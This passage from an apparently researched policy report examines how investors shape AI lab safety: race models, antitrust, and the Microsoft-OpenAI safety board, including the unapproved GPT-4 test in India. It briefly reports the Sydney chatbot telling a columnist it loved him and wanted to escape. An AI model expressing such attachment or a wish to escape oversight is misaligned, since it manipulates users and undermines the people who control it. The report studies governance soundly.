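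Gan also calculated that if every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power but remained free to choose its speed, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Some of the benefit would be lost because the labs would respond by racing faster.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other settings so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. When Gan started from a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowered it to about 4 percent. The comparison between one lab slowing and all of them slowing is more useful than any single number.

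Some evidence indicates that people behave like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game had no safety teams, boards or regulators, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to watch labs that are falling behind.

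### Owning part of several labs

Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds shares in competing companies, as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia do. Such an investor has less reason to care which lab wins.

Suppose an investor owns 15 percent of one lab and 10 percent of another, and winning would be worth the same to either lab. A win by the second lab is then worth two-thirds as much to the investor as a win by the first, so the investor's enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, is one-third. If both labs adopted that level of enmity in the two-team race above, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 25 percent. Sharing the winner's profits would have a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same race model to a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

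Gan's model gives a similar result. In the baseline, half of the labs' combined value depends on who wins, and reducing that share to a quarter cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 49 percent. An investor with equal shares in every lab and no other interests would go further and favour Gan's common rule, which is defined as whatever maximises the labs' combined value.

Common ownership can reduce investors' pressure on a lab without changing the lab's attitude. The labs choose how fast to go, and their founders, employees and other shareholders may care a great deal about winning.

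Common ownership could also harm customers, because an investor that profits from both labs has less reason to want either to cut prices or improve its products at the other's expense. The best-known evidence comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership by large funds had raised American ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed this, arguing that the pattern came from the airlines' market shares and not from who owned them. If the effect is real, an investor that makes the race between labs safer may also make AI more expensive, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it intended.

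### What cooperation needs

A lab may want to be careful and still cut corners because it expects its rivals to. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out when it makes sense to be careful anyway. Let p be the lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Being careful is worth *a* to the lab if the rival is careful too and *b* if it isn't. Cutting corners is worth *c* against a careful rival and *d* against a careless one. The lab should be careful if

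p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

From this they derived five conditions that favour cooperation:

- **High trust:** each lab thinks the other is likely to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a lab loses little if it is careful and its rival isn't.
- **Low advantage:** a lab gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if neither is careful.

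Investors can most directly affect a lab's exposure, which is how much it loses by being careful when its rival is not. In an invented example with two labs, each lab's payoff is 10 if both are careful, 9 if it alone cuts corners, 4 if both cut corners and 2 if it alone is careful. A lab should then be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Suppose its investor promised to keep funding it through a safety delay, and this raised the payoff for being careful alone from 2 to 3. The rival would then need to be only just over 50% likely to be careful.

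The revenue targets in Google's contract with Anthropic may discourage caution, because Anthropic could lose investment as well as sales if it held back a profitable model. Whether that matters in practice depends on the size and timing of the targets, which aren't public.

Trust is harder for an investor to supply. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can build trust by showing each other what they do, and that it can collapse quickly once one company suspects another. They also acknowledge that companies may not be able to tell whether one of them has kept its side of an agreement, which makes the agreement fragile even if everyone is honest.

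### What directors may do

Company law gives directors considerable freedom to put safety first. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Amazon's directors could support a delay at Anthropic because they thought an accident would damage Amazon's reputation, even if financial projections favored going ahead.

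Directors' decisions need some connection to the company's long-term interests. A Delaware court ruled in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) that Craigslist's directors could not justify a defensive measure against a shareholder simply by their wish to serve the community at the expense of the company's value. An investor's board that accepted a large loss purely for the public's benefit would have a weaker legal position, though directors seldom give that as their only reason.

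A lab's directors have more freedom if the lab is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI's main business both are. Delaware law requires these directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. In the worked example, they could reasonably either give up $4 billion to spare society an expected $10 billion or refuse to do so, because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest.

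Members of the public can't sue over the balance the directors strike, but shareholders in a listed company such as Anthropic can if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Amazon and Google hold far more than that, but they would be suing one of their largest customers. A small fund that cared about safety could sue more easily, though courts defer heavily to directors.

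OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that, on safety and security questions, its directors would consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The rule would also apply to any director an investor placed on the board.

Directors also have a duty to keep themselves informed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders argued that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A lab's directors would be wise to have a system for reporting dangerous test results to them, but this duty doesn't oblige them to delay a release once they know the results.

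### Whether antitrust law gets in the way

Antitrust law is usually lenient towards agreements between a supplier and its customer, and most deals between labs and investors are of this kind. It is stricter about agreements between competitors. Google is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor, so a promise between them about release dates could attract more suspicion than the same promise between Anthropic and a company that only made chips.

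In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their benefits. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether an agreement does more harm than good to competition. Safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous.

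In Europe the main obstacle is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen ways for AI companies to cooperate, some available at the time and others intended for when AI is more advanced, and concluded that several could infringe Article 101.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes little away from customers, but jointly deciding to hold back a model deprives them of it, at least in the short run. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes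 a scheme of this second kind, in which a lab whose model fails a dangerous-capability test pauses some of its work and tells other labs, which pause similar work. Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

There is now less official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The US agencies issued guidelines in 2000, but the Biden administration withdrew them at the end of its term, saying they were no longer reliable, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The agencies began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on it in July.

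Legal uncertainty has had some effect on what labs share with each other. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy their models. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share and said that clearer rules would help them do more. They went ahead despite this uncertainty, but protecting their models from copying benefits their business as well as security.

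The argument became much more heated in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

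Four subscribers to AI services sued on 18 September, alleging that the two companies, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The lawsuit doesn't show that anyone broke the law, but using a waiver request as evidence in this way could make other companies reluctant to ask for permission.

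A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360 reported in October that the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Senators Banks and Schiff had proposed a narrower exemption in July for labs that share information about threats, which would not cover an agreement to slow down.

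Many antitrust specialists think the labs don't need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to a panel of experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) and published their answers anonymously. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

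Antitrust law therefore seems a weak excuse for not sharing test methods or warnings, but a fairly good reason to be careful about agreeing on release dates. It also discourages investors from using shares in rival labs to slow the race between them. The Clayton Act restricts share purchases that reduce competition but exempts those made solely for investment. An investor that used its shares to make two rivals hold back their products could lose that exemption, whatever its motive.

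### Predictions that cases can test

Investors rarely explain why they supported or opposed a release, and a public statement in favour of safety costs them almost nothing. The best evidence would be a decision that cost the investor money, or a dispute in which its commercial interests pointed one way and safety the other. If the arguments above are right, such cases should show the following:

- Investors push hardest for safeguards against harms to their own customers and products, such as data leaks, and less hard against harms spread across the public.
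- They readily support testing and security work that takes little time, and resist long delays, especially once they have announced a product that depends on the model.
- An investor with guaranteed cloud payments, or with shares in a rival lab, tolerates delays better than one that depends on a single lab. Microsoft should have become more patient with OpenAI after it invested in Anthropic.
- Labs that have fallen behind shorten their safety work more often than leaders do, and their investors seldom object.
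- Competing labs share test methods and warnings well before they agree on release dates, and they put an agreement about dates in writing only if a government is involved.

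## Two joint safety boards: Google with DeepMind, Microsoft with OpenAI

At least twice, a lab and the company funding it have agreed to set up a shared body to review dangerous AI. DeepMind's founders secured an ethics board when they sold their company to Google in 2014, and Microsoft and OpenAI started what became the Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Both are good tests of safety partnerships, because a serious reviewer will eventually hold up something the funder wants to use or sell.

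### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought the whole company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, so the founders had to secure any safeguards before they signed. They asked that Google keep DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work and that an ethics board oversee its use.

The most detailed public account of the board comes from a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in *1843*, The Economist's magazine. Hodson reported that an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" gave the board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might build. One source thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal grounds to keep control of that technology, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight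 had been a priority from its early days.

Like OpenAI's AGI clause, the arrangement was meant to keep the most powerful future technology out of the funder's hands. It is unclear whether the ethics board had any say over the weaker systems that DeepMind was building.

The board may have met only once. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a single meeting of a DeepMind safety council at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt attended, as did Hassabis and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk left thinking the council was worthless. Musk wasn't a neutral observer, however. He and Hoffman, both outsiders on the council, had a conflict of interest because they were among the backers of OpenAI when it launched as a rival in December 2015. Isaacson's council and Hodson's board were probably the same body, but this is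 hard to confirm because Google never published the board's members, rules or decisions.

DeepMind tried other kinds of oversight. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid outsiders to review its health division, which was handling British patients' records. They published annual reports, some of them critical. As far as is known, this panel was closer to an independent check than the ethics board was, but it covered only one division, and it ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the health team. In 2017 DeepMind also opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, which had outside fellows but no power over projects.

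Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years seeking a separate legal structure, like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Instead, according to the Journal, a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

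By then DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google for money and computing power. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, to form Google DeepMind. The lab now has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by Legg. Members of both councils work for the company whose products they review, though they may still do careful work.

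The military condition did not last either. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Neither company has said whether the ethics board, if it still existed, was consulted.

### How the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to work

Microsoft described its joint board with OpenAI in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, which it submitted in October 2023 when the UK government asked AI companies for their safety policies before a summit. Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments" requiring anything similar.

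A review would go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI develops a model that passes a capability threshold, which the two companies have defined together.
2. Staff prepare documents on how they identified, measured and managed the model's risks. These cover attempts to make the model misbehave and, "as appropriate", evaluations by third parties.
3. The joint board reviews the model before its first release or its use in a later product. Part of this work is "model capability discovery", meaning finding out what the model can do.
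4. Microsoft then carries out its own review of the product built on the model, where it can add more safeguards and measure their effect.

Microsoft said the companies had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It said that for Bing Chat, the GPT-4 chatbot in its search engine, testers from both companies attacked the underlying model, and a Microsoft team then tested the chatbot over many rounds. Microsoft released the chatbot to a limited group first, filtered its output and capped the length of conversations.

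The two-stage design makes sense because OpenAI knows the model best and Microsoft built the product. The ability to write malware is a property of the model, but whether a chatbot becomes abusive after an hour of conversation also depends on the product.

But Microsoft left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the board. It didn't give the thresholds, or say whether they were based on test results, computing power or something else. It named no members and gave no voting rule, so it isn't clear whether either company could block the other. The details are still "opaque", the word used in *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post that collected the few public mentions of the board.

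The board apparently had to approve releases, since both its critics and Microsoft have described it that way. In 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw defended the company's GPT-4 launch by saying that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved the technology. But in its 2023 submission, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had been through the joint board's process. Perhaps the process began in 2021 and the board got its name and final form later. Even so, the public can't tell which body approved GPT-4.

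### The test in India

Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained to Microsoft in November 2022 about a chatbot that called itself Sydney. The complaint attracted little attention until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing and Sydney told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Microsoft then told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

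In a June 2024 New York Times story, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, alleged that Microsoft had bypassed the joint board. He said Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test after reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider launch.

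Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with approval. There was good reason at that point to be cautious about the allegation, since Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article, that Microsoft disputed it, and that confidentiality agreements might explain why the whistleblowers offered so few details.

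Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, so its earlier denial was wrong on the central fact. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the confirmation after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, though Microsoft seems to have made a similar admission in June 2024, soon after the denial. The confirmation is the strongest evidence in the affair because Microsoft had no obvious reason to admit to the test unless it had happened.

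Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of their account, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam also writes that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Some staff may have known when the directors didn't, or someone may have confused this warning with a more general one. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into its search engine because reducing the strange and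 inaccurate answers might take time, but Microsoft launched it anyway.

As far as anyone knows, the Indian test did little harm. A rude chatbot upset some people, who hadn't been told they were trying an unreleased model. The failure matters more as a sign of how the board would cope with a dangerous model. It also deprived Microsoft of useful information. If the complaints from India had gone into a proper review in November, Microsoft might have fixed Sydney's behaviour before the February launch, or at least launched it with a cap on conversation length.

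The episode fits the prediction that investors will resist delays once they are committed to a product. Microsoft had agreed to joint review in 2021, when few of its products depended on OpenAI's models and a delay would have done it little harm. By late 2022 it was preparing to challenge Google in search.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to oversee the company, including its part in joint reviews. Several former directors and executives say Altman misrepresented those reviews to them.

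According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

If this is right, it reflects badly on Altman but fairly well on the joint board, because it means approval wasn't automatic. Nobody has said publicly whether the board had rejected the other two features or hadn't yet reviewed them, or whether OpenAI released them anyway.

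The directors also learned about India by chance. According to Madhyamam, someone mentioned it informally to Tasha McCauley, another director, after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't brought it up. Toner made a broader complaint on a podcast in May 2024, saying Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024).

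A third account concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. It came up in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. In a recorded deposition shown to jurors, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go to the Deployment Safety Board, and that this wasn't true, according to AI Directory. McCauley gave a similar account in her deposition and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms.

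The testimony is stronger evidence of what Altman said than of what happened to the model. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. But the Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo made this claim while questioning David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, who was there to give an opinion assuming Molo's facts were true. Schizer said directors couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no first-hand knowledge of the release, and estimated that Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

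### How far to trust the witnesses

Almost everyone who has spoken about these events had a stake in them. Musk owned a competing AI company, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out that he could gain by obstructing OpenAI's commercial plans. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and had a reason to justify that decision. Murati has since founded her own AI company. Altman was defending his company and his reputation, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility.

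Some details make the accounts more believable. Murati gave hers under oath, and she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Her support for him makes a simple grudge less likely. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. The allegation about India turned out to be right about the model, although Microsoft had flatly denied it.

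The three witnesses aren't fully independent, though, and their similar accounts are weaker evidence if two of them first heard the story from the third. Toner and McCauley sat on the same board and may have relied on the same documents and conversations.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims were about OpenAI's duties to its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was telling the truth about whether a particular model had skipped a review.

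OpenAI has defended its safety record in general terms. In 2024 a spokesperson told the New York Times that the company was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and said that employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline. OpenAI also announced that year that a law firm hired by its new directors had found the old board did not remove Altman over product safety. Microsoft said in 2023 that it was still learning from the joint process and expected it to change. Neither company has published a detailed explanation of how the Indian test went ahead without approval.

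### Whether the board still exists

Microsoft and OpenAI don't appear to have announced whether the board still exists. Their public statements about the October 2025 and April 2026 contract changes covered licences, revenue and cloud services in some detail, but not joint review. The "appropriate safety guardrails" of 2025 may or may not include the board.

OpenAI now has its own reviewer, the Safety and Security Committee of its non-profit board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that it oversees the company's risk management. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, reports that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. Microsoft has no known role in the committee.

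If the joint board still exists, it probably matters less than it did. OpenAI can now sell its models through any cloud provider, so an agreement with Microsoft alone no longer covers all the main routes to customers. Microsoft also sells Anthropic's models, and the two companies haven't announced a similar board.

### What a joint board can and can't do

A second reviewer is useful if it notices things the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab and its investor would each overlook a serious flaw one time in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only one time in 25. But if they used the same tests and wanted the same launch date, they might miss the same flaws, and the second review would add almost nothing. Microsoft had some advantages as a second reviewer, including its own testing team and long experience running products for the public, but it wanted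 the launch at least as much as OpenAI did.

A joint board could also force a pause if neither company could release a model without the other's consent. This may be the best argument for such boards, because a worried lab could stop an impatient investor, or the other way round. According to the accounts above, OpenAI was worried about the Bing launch and Microsoft went ahead anyway, so OpenAI either had no veto or chose not to use one.

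The board had no published rules, so even the Indian breach is harder to define. Microsoft's submission required a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft could have argued that a small trial in one country was an experiment rather than a release or deployment. A clearer rule would cover any use of the model by members of the public who hadn't agreed to test it.

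Neither company has said that the board included anyone from outside. Outside members wouldn't have lost money from a delay, and might have objected when others preferred to drop the matter. DeepMind's experience suggests choosing them carefully, since two of the outsiders who met at SpaceX soon backed a competitor.

The easiest improvement might have been to give OpenAI's directors the joint board's minutes, which the companies could still have kept confidential. Toner could then have quickly checked whether the board had approved one feature or three. The minutes alone wouldn't have revealed the test in India, because nobody had asked the board to review it. To find that, someone would have had to compare the board's approvals with a sample of the models Microsoft was running.

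Finally, nothing public suggests that Microsoft lost money, access or anything else for skipping the review. OpenAI would have found it hard to impose a penalty anyway, because it depended on Microsoft for computing power and Microsoft already had the model. A lab has more leverage if it keeps a new model on systems that its investor can't use until the board approves the release. This is difficult to arrange when the investor owns the data centres, but the investor would at least have to break into those systems to skip a review, whereas in 2022 Microsoft only had to leave out a step.

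## Disputes that showed who decides

OpenAI never publicly challenged Microsoft over the test in India, so the episode is weak evidence of which company would have won an open dispute. Three later disputes became public. Witnesses have testified about the 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, two state attorneys general published the terms that settled the dispute over the company's 2025 restructuring, and courts and reporters have documented much of Anthropic's 2026 clashes with the US government.

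### Altman's dismissal, November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion that year. It had no seat on the board and got almost no warning of the dismissal.

Satya Nadella gave Microsoft's account in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said he couldn't get clear reasons from the directors and called their conduct "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. He worried that OpenAI's employees would leave en masse. He tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and he tried to hire Altman and Brockman before they could start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft also prepared to take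 in much of OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that he had helped Altman return.

On the Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. All but one of the directors who had voted to remove him stepped down.

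Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Hundreds of AI researchers can't easily continue their work elsewhere, because few employers have enough chips for them. Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft could carry on the work even if OpenAI disappeared. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff.

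It's hard to know whether Altman would have returned without Microsoft. Employees had their own reasons to want him back. For example, the crisis had put in doubt a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman could probably have raised money elsewhere, which may be why Nadella was so keen to keep him away from Google.

The dismissal doesn't seem to have been mainly about safety. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and the law firm that later reviewed the decision reached a similar conclusion. Former directors say, however, that they stopped trusting Altman partly because he misled them about safety reviews. Microsoft helped to defeat the board when it used its most basic power, dismissing the chief executive, and not when it tried to hold back a dangerous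 model. Any later safety decision by that board would have depended on the same power.

Microsoft had worried about relying on OpenAI well before the crisis. In an April 2022 email shown at the trial, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported. IBM had chosen Microsoft's software for its early personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the business.

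After Altman's return, Microsoft got an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, through which it might have learned of another dismissal in advance. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in the new board's direction. However, Microsoft had no seat when it helped to bring Altman back.

Amazon, Google and Nvidia had no known part in the crisis, except that Altman might have gone to Google. None of them was known to own shares in OpenAI at the time.

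### OpenAI's restructuring

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's business capped what investors could earn. The company wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would make it easier to raise money. It at first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight.

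OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure because Microsoft held contractual rights to a share of OpenAI's profits and to its technology, and OpenAI couldn't convert those rights into shares on its own. OpenAI was also short of time because SoftBank, another investor, could cut billions from a promised investment if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had become so hostile that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.

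Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27 percent, a longer licence and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing business first. These terms are all commercial, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft asked for or resisted any of the safety conditions that came with the restructuring.

Those conditions came from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, who holds the office, began her review in October 2024. After she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the non-profit's oversight. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI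 recapitalization* (2025) lists what she obtained in return for not objecting. Apart from the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, the main safety conditions were:

- The non-profit alone appoints the directors of the business, and can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the non-profit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
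- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the business but can attend all its board meetings and receives the directors' papers.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI makes these promises easier to enforce. The non-profit and the business must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. They must also send the attorney general the contract and any material changes. If OpenAI breaks the memorandum's terms, the attorney general can take it to court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

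The terms also require OpenAI's business to get the non-profit's written approval before issuing any new kind of share that carries a vote on directors, so Microsoft can't get a director onto the board simply by investing more.

On paper, the committee has the power to stop a release that Microsoft wants. Outsiders have little way to tell whether it uses that power. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a few other structural changes, but not before it releases a model. The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review those changes. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions.

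The committee may also be less separate from the business than it looks. Only two of the non-profit's directors, including Kolter, have to stay off the business's board, so the other committee members can be directors of the company whose product they might have to stop.

Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had achieved. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, counted the committee's power and the mission-only rule as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The committee is not known to have halted a release. This may be because every model was ready, because the committee asked for changes in private, or because it is reluctant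 to say no.

Amazon, Google and Nvidia have no known role in the safety conditions either.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over contract wording. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed in early 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also made Anthropic the first American company to be labelled a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps its models out of military contracts.

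The dispute could have become very expensive for Anthropic's investors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, according to BCLP, a law firm that filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military. If the order had held, they might have had to choose between those sales and a lab they partly owned. Amodei argued that the law behind the label applied only to specific Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

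In March, Microsoft backed Anthropic in court by asking a federal judge in California to suspend the label. It argued that the label would hurt Microsoft and other contractors that had built Anthropic's technology into their products. It also objected that the Pentagon was using a policy meant for foreign adversaries to settle a contract dispute, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026). Opposing a major customer took some courage, though Microsoft was also protecting its own products.

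Amazon and Google don't appear to have filed their own briefs in that case, but they kept selling Claude through their clouds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less supportive. When asked that month how Anthropic could have handled the talks better, he replied that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

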